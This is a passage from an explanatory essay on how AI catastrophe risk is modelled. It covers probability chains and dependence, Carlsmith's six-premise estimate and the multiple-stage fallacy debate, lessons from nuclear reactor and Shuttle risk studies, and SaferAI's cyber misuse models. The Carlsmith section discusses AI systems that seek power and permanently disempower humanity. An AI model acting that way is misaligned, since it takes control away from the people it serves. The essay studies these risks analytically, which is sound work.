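The error can be far larger when the individual probabilities are small, as developers hope the failure rates of their safeguards are. Five independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail in one attempt out of 100,000. Suppose instead that one attacker in 20 has a tool that gets past each safeguard 90% of the time, while the rest get past each one about 6% of the time. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, but all five now fail in about 3% of attempts, roughly 3,000 times as often. A developer who tested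 the safeguards separately would measure the same 10% in both cases.

Conditional probabilities avoid this error in principle. In the five-step attack, the correct figures are 0.5 for the first step and then 0.82, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. Their product is 0.30. SaferAI asks its experts for conditional figures, but these are hard to estimate because the expert has to move from 0.5 to 0.82 after imagining a single success. An expert who raised each later figure only to 0.65 would get a product of 0.09, less than a third of the correct answer.

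Murray and colleagues also treat the chance of success and the number of attackers as independent, although they expect more people to try when success is more likely. This error may be tolerable. If AI is equally likely to leave 10 groups with a 2% success rate or to produce 30 groups with a 10% rate, multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives 1.2 successes per round of attempts. The true average is 1.6, a third higher, but this difference is small compared with the other uncertainties in SaferAI's totals.

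According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume independence, rarely with justification. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Correcting for this takes a lot of work because it means estimating the dependence between each pair of parameters, and five parameters have 10 pairs while ten have 45. Even an estimate for every pair may not be enough. If two fair coin flips decide whether A and B happen, and C happens only when exactly one of them does, then every pair of events is independent, but all three can never happen together.

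Modellers have two main ways to represent dependence. If they can name the common cause, they can add it to a Bayesian network as a shared parent, a variable with arrows to every step it affects. The five-step attack then needs 11 probabilities instead of five: one for the AI being good, and two for each step, depending on whether it is. Each extra probability is another guess that can change the result. If the chance that the AI is good were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the attack's chance of success would fall from 0.30 to 0.18. Murray and colleagues recommend shared parents but are inconsistent about whether their cyber models have them. They write in one passage that they left them out for simplicity, and in another that they used them for shared causes such as an attacker's skill.

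If modellers cannot name the cause of the dependence, they can use a copula, a mathematical function that links separately estimated probabilities without changing any of them. They must then choose the type of copula and estimate how strongly the steps are linked. Jackson and colleagues warn that such additions may be so uncertain that they defeat their purpose, and consider this a good reason to keep models small. But leaving dependence out is also a guess, because it assumes the dependence is zero. When a common cause is as plausible as the AI's general ability, including it as a shared parent with rough estimates is probably better than assuming no dependence.

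### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known dispute about long chains in AI risk concerns the estimate that Joe Carlsmith made while at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked how likely it was that AI systems seeking power for themselves would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. He gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

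| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how gaining power would affect the world | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
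| Some systems in use seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%. He invited readers to substitute their own forecasts of AI progress. A reader who is now certain of the first premise and accepts his other five figures gets about 8%.

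Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already objected to this way of reasoning in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He argues that people who imagine the early stages happening do not adjust their probabilities for the later ones enough. They may also treat optional stages as required. And because they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

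His main example is an article from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave each a probability of 50%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump's early success was evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, which made him more likely to pass the remaining stages. The same is true of the five-step attack, where the chance of a fifth success after four is 0.9.

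A single striking forecast does not show how often people make this mistake. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. The participant remembered its top forecasters using the method all the time and did not recall anyone thinking it inaccurate.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied the objection to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He pointed out that someone who tries to be reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

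He also tried the method on himself, and put the risk at 77% with a three-premise version of the argument and 69% with all six premises. Correct conditional probabilities would give the same product however finely he divided the argument, so the drop suggests that the bias is real and affects even someone guarding against it. But these were one person's quick guesses, rounded to the nearest 5%, and a fall from 77% to 69% is far too small to explain a figure of 5%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about AI itself. Carlsmith's own three-premise version also gave about 5%, but this is a weak check because he had tried to keep his figures consistent.

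The choice of which outcome to divide into required steps matters more. Soares sketched an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. Middling probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not his real estimates, but they show that equally moderate-looking guesses can put the risk at 5% or at 77.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might well survive even if not all three conditions hold. Yudkowsky had found the same fault in arguments for low risk, which treated steps as required when they were not.

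Carlsmith's broader reply was that some events really do need many things to happen. For example, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, is very unlikely, and nobody should raise that estimate for fear of a fallacy. Requirements can also go unnoticed in a short argument that a longer one would state. If an underlying factor links the stages, he would make it a premise, much as a modeller adds a shared parent to a network. He also noted that some stages may be linked mainly because their outcomes are evidence about whose view of AI is right. How hard it is to make AI safe has no obvious connection with how well governments respond, but if the pessimists proved right about one, it would be reasonable to trust them more about the other.

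The conditional probability in the fifth premise is hard to estimate even for someone who knows about the problem. An AI that had done a trillion dollars of damage would have shown that it was powerful and that people had failed to control it, so total loss of control would look more likely. Soares thought few systems could do that much damage without also being able to cause a total loss of control. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and considered revising his estimate of 40%. Raising it to 80% would have doubled the total probability to about 10%. But a disaster on that scale might also lower the probability by frightening governments into stopping the most dangerous work. Carlsmith thought a sufficiently vivid one would, while Soares pointed to the world's poor response to the coronavirus pandemic. We can't work out which effect is larger from a general rule about multiplying probabilities.

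Yudkowsky's objection holds when people estimate each stage in isolation, or when the outcome does not require every stage. It does not justify dismissing every small product, because multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the probability that all the stages occur. Someone who guesses the total directly still relies on the same requirements, but has not examined them. A practical test is to divide the argument into stages in two or three different ways. If the total keeps falling as the stages get finer, the estimates for the later stages are probably too low.

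### Causes that nobody has listed

A leak term is the probability that causes not listed in a model produce the event. It works like another branch under an OR gate. In the fault tree for the reactor's water supply, the listed causes gave the top event a probability of 0.0298. With a leak of 0.02, the probability becomes 1 − (0.9702 × 0.98), or about 0.049.

In a field with good records, analysts can estimate the leak, which is the probability of failure from unlisted causes, by checking what share of past failures had causes missing from their fault trees. AI catastrophes have no such records, so analysts have to choose a value, and that choice can determine most of the result. If the listed routes to a catastrophe add up to 1 in 10,000 a year, a leak of 1 in 1,000 a year makes the total 11 times as high.

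Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero in SaferAI's models for simplicity. They acknowledge that the term is important and do not claim to have found every path to a successful attack. They kept some steps broad, which makes up for part of the omission because a broad estimate already allows for unlisted routes, but this cannot make up for whole missing scenarios. They mention that AI agents could attack self-driving vehicles with AI-driven worms (programs that spread by themselves), but thought it acceptable to favour familiar attacks because they were looking only 12 months ahead. That is reasonable for ransomware but much less so for catastrophes, because a large part of what people fear is a kind of attack that nobody has seen before.

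Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported on in September 2026 also warned that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk, because the scenarios chosen cover just a fraction of the possibilities. Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Carlsmith likewise describes his estimate as a lower bound, since someone might, for instance, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases, and he doubts that they make up more than half of the risk.

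A model that omits some routes to harm gives a lower bound only if its figures for the listed routes are not too high. SaferAI's cyber models do not account for safeguards or new defences, so "lower bound" is a little too strong for their totals, which could be too high or too low.

The same kind of omission misled military planners in a different way. Suppose a planner wants to stop an army from moving supplies across a river. The planner knows of two bridges and has an independent 90% chance of closing each one, so the plan appears to have an 81% chance of success. If the army also knows of a ford that has a 50% chance of staying usable, the true chance of success is about 40%.

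A developer might know of two routes by which people could misuse an AI model, and have a 90% chance of keeping each one closed for a year. The risk of misuse then appears to be 19%. If the developer has missed a third route, which has a 50% chance of staying closed, the risk is about 60%. This is the same calculation as the planner's, because both people need every one of their opponents' routes to be closed. Missing a route makes both overconfident, the planner about success and the developer about safety. American planners made this mistake with Iraq's bridges in 1991.

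Two errors that may partly cancel in a military plan compound in a model of AI catastrophe. When a plan has several required steps that share a favourable cause, treating them as independent makes success look less likely than it is, while omitting one of the enemy's options makes it look more likely. In a model of AI catastrophe, treating linked steps as independent and omitting a route to harm both make the harm look less likely.

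### When the whole argument is wrong

A leak term allows for causes missing from an otherwise sound model. It does not allow for the chance that the model is wrong altogether. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

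P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report gives the risk of a catastrophe as one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about eleven in a million, and about ten of those eleven come from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The same correction hardly affects a moderate estimate. If the report had given a risk of 10%, the corrected figure would be 9.9%. Doubt about the model lowers a confident prediction of success. The influence net in the 2001 war game gave a probability of 0.87 that Red would decide against aggression. A commander who thought the net had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and would return to its starting figure of 0.25 if it was, should have used about 0.75.

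Ord and colleagues offer some evidence on how often arguments are flawed. One statistical analysis suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. A safety analysis for a particle collider in New York State took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the reported risk.

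Specialists can also miss a pathway in a purely physical system, which does not adapt, although Mattis was right that closed systems are easier to predict. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo predicted an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, and it reached 15 million. Their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium that supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

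An AI risk model should probably be assigned a much higher chance of error than a physics paper. If the model had a 20% chance of being wrong, and the risk of catastrophe in that case were 1%, a stated risk of one in a million would become about 2,000 in a million. But nobody has good evidence for either percentage. Ord and colleagues say that people have very little idea how likely a disaster is if a safety argument fails. Their formula is a good reason to disbelieve a very small stated risk, but it does not provide a reliable figure to replace it.

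Some people thought the argument was too powerful, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. This reply limits the argument to hazards with a plausible mechanism, which AI misuse certainly has. Finding a flaw in a safety analysis also does not show that the danger is real. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers noticed that its safety analysis had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence than it was, since nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower.

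### Using several models

A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce the chance of error. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the calculated probability falls from eleven in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Physicists used this approach to assess the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would evaporate at once, and that if they did not, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

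This benefit also depends on the arguments being independent. If half of each argument's chance of error comes from a shared assumption, the risk falls only to about six in a million. AI risk models may well have this problem, because their builders draw on many of the same experts, benchmarks and catalogues of attacks.

Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need many models with different structures, and they suggest comparing or averaging the results. Where the results differ widely, modellers can find out which assumptions are responsible. Averaging is harder to justify because no model has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. Weather forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well, but here the weights would be another guess.

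The calculated probability also depends on how the results of different models are averaged. If three models give a risk of 0.001%, 0.1% and 5%, their ordinary average is 1.7%, nearly all of it from the highest figure. Their geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three figures multiplied together, is 0.08%. The ordinary average is correct if exactly one of the models is right and each is equally likely to be that one, but there is rarely much reason to believe either condition holds. Modellers can avoid choosing a method by publishing the three figures side by side, but a regulator with a risk threshold of 1% would then have to choose one.

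## Whether the models can be checked against outcomes

Jackson and colleagues describe a dilemma in checking AI risk models: nobody can show that a model is valid without testing it against outcomes, but people build these models to prevent the outcomes that would test them.

Years without a catastrophe give little support to a low estimate of its probability. If an event has a constant annual probability p, the chance of n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n uneventful years, an analyst can therefore be 95% confident only that the annual probability is below about 3/n. Supporting an estimate of 1 in 10,000 this way would take about 30,000 years. The nuclear industry can gather evidence faster because 100 reactors running for one year provide 100 reactor-years of experience. For a global catastrophe, each year provides only one year of experience because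 there is only one world to observe.

Advocates of AI risk models often cite nuclear power as a precedent. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of that industry's improvement in safety. Modelling could have helped even if the calculated probabilities were poor, since an engineer can find a weak valve without knowing the exact chance of a meltdown. The nuclear record is long enough to examine separately whether modelling improved safety and whether its probabilities were accurate.

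### The Reactor Safety Study

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) traces the search for a believable probability of reactor disaster to 1953, when a statistician at General Electric proposed to examine each link in the chain of events leading to one and combine the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it couldn't produce realistic probabilities, partly because it had trouble imagining all the paths to failure. In the mid-1960s, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, put the annual probability of a catastrophic accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission blamed the contractor's large error on common causes, in which one event makes several components fail, and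 did not publish the work.

The next attempt was the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 people for three years. They used event trees and fault trees to analyse two reactors in detail, then applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running in the United States by about 1980. They put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They thought their probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of five.

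At the time, American reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the 3/n rule, that record showed only that the rate was probably below 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The claimed rate was about 300 times lower, and only the model supported a figure that low.

### The 1978 review and Three Mile Island

After complaints in Congress that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the commission appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. They could not tell whether the calculated probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. They blamed thin data, faulty statistics and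 the difficulty of quantifying failures with a common cause.

Some of the errors they found, such as missing pathways and common causes, would make the risk look too low. Others would make it look too high, including pessimistic assumptions borrowed from regulation and the failure to allow for operators who improvise. People who adapt can reduce a risk as well as increase it. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, and the operators made emergency repairs to shut the reactors down.

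In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, an interviewer asked Lewis whether this meant that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were. Lewis said that was exactly right. One member of the panel, Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote, where he doubted that analysts could apply the method well enough to give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. His doubt applies with more force to AI, where people want models mainly for risks on which experience provides very little evidence.

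In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and cooling water escaped. Because the instruments were ambiguous, the operators misunderstood what was happening and shut down pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted.

Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, when most safety work concentrated on large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect this finding. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the study as prophetic and says the accident restored its credibility.

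The team was right about the type of accident, and right that the containment building would hold if the core were severely damaged, but did not foresee how the accident would happen, so "prophetic" is a little generous. According to Bartel, the study contained no sequence in which operators turned off pumps they needed because they had misread an instrument. The team had also analysed a reactor of a different design. Still, they had published a ranking that surprised other specialists, and the next serious accident fit it. This is better evidence than a ranking drawn up afterwards, though a single accident cannot confirm the whole list.

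### Calculated and observed core melts

Three Mile Island is weaker evidence about the figure of 1 in 20,000. By 1978 the largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years. The study's central estimate implies a 1.5% chance of a core melt in that time, and the top of its stated range implies about 7%. The accident was therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low, but it could also have been bad luck.

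Reviewers for the power industry agreed that the Reactor Safety Study's stated range might be too narrow, but disagreed about how much. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, cites an industry report that found the error bounds perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so.

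By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five of them had suffered core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The comparison with the study depends on how one counts:

| Method of counting | Core melts | Observed rate per reactor-year | Compared with the study's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reactor separately | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 7 times as high |
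| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 4 times as high |

Only the second rate is within the study's factor of five. It makes sense to count Fukushima once in a statistical test, because the same tsunami disabled all three reactors, and three times when estimating how many reactors will melt. Rasmussen's team had also studied only American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different.

Three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with true rates from about one per 23,000 reactor-years to one per 1,700. The study's central estimate falls just inside that range. So after more than half a century of commercial nuclear power, the accident count still could not firmly exclude an estimate that may have been several times too low.

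Robert Budnitz, who served on the 1978 panel and later directed the commission's research, said at the commission in 2015 that the study's frequencies were "more or less right" and that it had missed no important accident sequences. He was an expert on the subject, but he had also helped to promote the study's method. The panel was not convinced by the study's claim that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk. The Fukushima accident, in which an earthquake caused the tsunami, suggests that the panel was right to question that claim.

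### The Space Shuttle

NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s but moved away from them because the numbers were so uncertain. In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, gave NASA's risk estimates in an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, on the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

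The 24 successful flights before the accident were weak evidence about which estimate was right. The chance of completing them without a loss was 79% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000. After the loss on the 25th flight, the full record favoured the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 by nearly 800 to 1. The Shuttle eventually flew 135 times and NASA lost two, or about 1 in 68. Outcomes can therefore discredit a very low risk estimate almost immediately, but only after a disaster has happened.

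NASA could have checked its estimate before that disaster. Feynman cited a record of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought careful engineering might achieve a failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not 1 in 1,000. A manager who believed the Shuttle's rate was 1 in 100,000 had to explain why it would be about 4,000 times as reliable as those rockets. Nobody can test an estimate of catastrophic AI risk this way, because there is no similar record of past AI systems comparable to the ones people fear.

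NASA also had near misses and misread them. A failed rubber seal in one of the Shuttle's boosters caused the Challenger accident, and hot gas had eroded these seals on earlier flights. On one flight it had burned a third of the way through a seal, which officials described as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

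### What made these checks possible

Nuclear analysts could test parts of their models because reactors share standard components, such as pumps and valves, whose failures operators record. Many similar reactors also ran for decades, and rules required operators to report faults, which let analysts learn from near misses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that analysts can use a risk study to judge how serious an actual event was, such as the discovery of a broken emergency pump.

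In the earlier example of a reactor with two pumps and a valve, learning that the first pump was broken all year raises the chance of failure from 3% to about 21%, so the year counts as roughly a fifth of an accident. Analysts can add up such fractions across many reactors and compare the total with the model's prediction. This provides evidence much sooner than waiting for meltdowns, but it relies on the same fault tree, so it cannot reveal a branch that the tree leaves out.

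AI lacks most of these advantages. Developers replace their AI models every few months, so a failure rate measured on one may not hold for the next. Jackson and colleagues report that nobody documents near misses well. Participants in their workshop wanted a neutral body to collect reports, like the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs that system because airlines were reluctant to share information directly with their regulator.

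Better reporting would help most with frequent failures. Millions of people may use the same AI model, so its developer can learn within days how often users get past a certain safeguard. The developer learns much less about attackers who hide. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes, and that victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations. Unlike equipment failures, such as a broken pump, attacks can be deliberately concealed, and other attackers can learn from them.

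### Partial checks for AI

The most direct substitute for testing a model on catastrophes is to test it on smaller harms. In backtesting, modellers give the model information from the past and compare its output with what happened next. This can expose gross errors, such as predicting ten times as many ransomware attacks as were recorded. But Jackson and colleagues warn that sources differ widely about damage, even in cybersecurity. As attackers build AI into their work in ways that others cannot see, it also becomes harder to establish a baseline for what would have happened without it.

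A model can also pass a check against small harms and still be badly wrong about large ones. In the earlier example, one attacker in 20 has a tool that gets past all five safeguards. A modeller who treats the safeguards as independent will underestimate breaches of two safeguards by a factor of about four, which might look like an acceptable error if the records are poor. The same modeller will underestimate breaches of all five by a factor of about 3,000.

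Modellers can also test one step of a risk model at a time. In an uplift study, researchers might give an AI model to some novice hackers but not others, and compare how many in each group complete a task. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the result with the risk model's estimate before adding the result to the risk model. Data that have already shaped an estimate cannot be used to test it. Touzet and colleagues also call for research to validate the link between laboratory tests and real-world risk.

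Such trials are evidence about the step they cover, but many steps cannot be tested this way. Nobody can run a realistic trial with a leading state's cyber spies, and a trial can measure only AI that already exists. Researchers would also need 3,000 attempts without a success, by the 3/n rule, to show that a step succeeds less than once in 1,000 times. Software can make that many attempts to break a safeguard, but recruiting enough volunteers for a laboratory study would be hard. And good data on each step would not reveal a sequence of events that the model leaves out, as Three Mile Island showed.

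Sensitivity analysis does not require data on outcomes. The modeller varies each input over its plausible range, and the more the result changes, the more an error in that input matters and the more the input deserves further research. When SaferAI did this with its cyber models, all four factors in its formula contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so measuring any one of them better would not make the totals much more certain. The analysis does not test the diagram itself, so a cause that the modeller left out appears to have no influence.

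A related check is whether rankings stay the same when different experts supply the inputs or the model's structure changes. Two models may disagree about total damage but agree that one safeguard would prevent more harm than another. Jackson and colleagues regard such agreement as encouraging. The Reactor Safety Study gives this view some support, since its ranking of accident types held up better than its stated uncertainty.

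But agreement can also come from shared assumptions. German engineers who studied one of their own reactors with techniques similar to Rasmussen's got similar results, which showed that others could repeat the method but was much weaker evidence that the method was right. SaferAI's own rankings are also not very stable so far. In many of the scenarios, gaining initial access to a network was among the steps where AI as of October 2025 helped attackers most, but in others the estimates implied that AI made this step less likely to succeed. This may be because the attacks really differ, or because the simulated experts tended to narrow the ranges they were given.

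Perhaps the simplest check is to list the model's assumptions, with the evidence for each, and review them whenever something relevant changes. Jackson and colleagues consider this more tractable than validating the whole model. It can show that an estimate is out of date before anyone suffers a loss, but not that the estimate was ever right.

### The cyber estimates and the events of 2026

SaferAI's nine cyber models should be among the easiest to check, since they deal mostly with attacks that happen every year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, presents its results as illustrations rather than forecasts. The results still imply that damage should rise as AI improves, other things being equal. The workshop report of September 2026, which shares several authors with the cyber models, discusses why backtesting is difficult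 but does not compare the models' estimates with what happened in 2026.

SaferAI's hypothetical AI solves every task in Cybench and BountyBench. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, has since essentially saturated Cybench, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later beat the faster trend.

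The effect of this on the amount of harm is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model had become at finding flaws. Serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage of its models for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined.

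The disclosures continued to rise. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted around 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. None of these figures measures attacks or losses. Once owners fix a flaw, attackers can no longer use it, so the spike might come before a fall in damage. But attackers can also learn where to look from the disclosures, so damage might rise if owners are slow to install the fixes.

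Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. This is a very weak check against outcomes because it covers only a few weeks. It is also a poor test of SaferAI's estimates, which assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos Preview, and defenders were using it to repair their software.

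Annual loss figures might not settle the question either. SaferAI's ranges for ransomware damage to smaller businesses are so wide that $200 million a year would fall well within the range for either level of AI. For a useful test, the modellers would have to narrow their predictions and say beforehand which loss records they would accept, how long attackers would take to adopt a new model, and how they would allow for better defences. Otherwise they could attribute low losses to good defences and high losses to AI, much as both sides in the dispute over effects-based operations claimed the same wars as evidence.

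## Which decisions the models can support

A risk model that nobody can check against outcomes may still be good enough for some decisions, because decisions differ in how much accuracy they need. Jackson and colleagues expect the same model to be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. Four common uses, from the least demanding to the most, are:

| Use | What the model must get right |
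|---|---|
| Listing pathways to a harm | Which steps lead to the harm, and how they connect |
| Ranking safeguards | Which safeguards prevent more harm than others |
| Deciding what to measure next | How uncertain each input is, and which inputs could change a decision |
| Enforcing a risk threshold | An upper limit on the total risk |

Listing pathways does not require numbers. Murray and colleagues consider it valuable on its own, partly because it can reveal capabilities that are dangerous only in combination. An AI model that finds software flaws might not worry anyone until it can also write code to exploit them. When Deptula learned of Iraq's backup air defence centres, he changed the 1991 bombing plan without needing to estimate a probability.

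A model can rank safeguards correctly even if its risk totals are wrong. For example, if it overestimates the risk from every pathway by a factor of ten, the ranking stays the same.

To decide what to measure next, the modeller also has to know how wrong each input might be. The least certain input is not always the best one to study. Suppose estimates of the damage per attack span a factor of ten, but the damage is the same whichever route the attackers take. A better estimate could not change the ranking of safeguards by harm prevented, though it might show that none of them is worth its cost.

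Enforcing a threshold is the hardest use, because a model that omits some pathways may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound above the threshold gives a regulator good reason to stop a release, but one below it does not show that the release is safe. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates for thresholds, while an estimate that only gets the direction right may be enough to choose between safeguards. They also expect the two uses to need different models, since a threshold fixed in advance favours a simple model that other people can rerun.

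### When two models rank safeguards alike

Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement between models may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of any one of them. Suppose two risk models cover the same three routes of attack, and a developer has a safeguard for each route that would halve the harm done that way:

| Route | Annual harm, model 1 | Safeguard prevents | Annual harm, model 2 | Safeguard prevents |
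|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | $25 million | $600 million | $300 million |
| B | $30 million | $15 million | $250 million | $125 million |
| C | $20 million | $10 million | $150 million | $75 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $1 billion | |

The totals differ tenfold, but a developer who can afford only one safeguard should choose A under either model. However, if A costs $40 million a year, it is worth buying only under model 2. A regulator with a limit of $500 million a year would approve the AI system under model 1 and reject it under model 2.

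Both models could have the ranking wrong, because both assume that attackers give up when a safeguard blocks them. Suppose instead that the attackers on route A are skilled enough that 80% of those blocked find another way to do the same damage, while the attackers on routes B and C cannot. Safeguard A then prevents only $5 million of harm in model 1 and $60 million in model 2, which makes it the worst choice in both.

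A developer can guard against this by working out how large an error would reverse the ranking. Safeguard A stays ahead of B as long as fewer than 40% of blocked attackers switch to another route in model 1, or fewer than 58% in model 2. Perhaps nobody knows the exact share, but red teaming might show whether most skilled attackers can find another route. The developer should therefore measure this share next, rather than total damage.

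### What the rules demand and what developers do

Measure 3.3 of the European Union's code of practice calls for providers of the most advanced AI models to model systemic risks, and the code also calls for estimates of those risks. Because the code does not define "state of the art" modelling, it is unclear whether a diagram without probabilities would satisfy Measure 3.3. The AI Act is the law behind the code, and the act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The EU postponed other parts of the act, on high-risk uses of AI, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025),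 a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year when the whole act is expected to apply.

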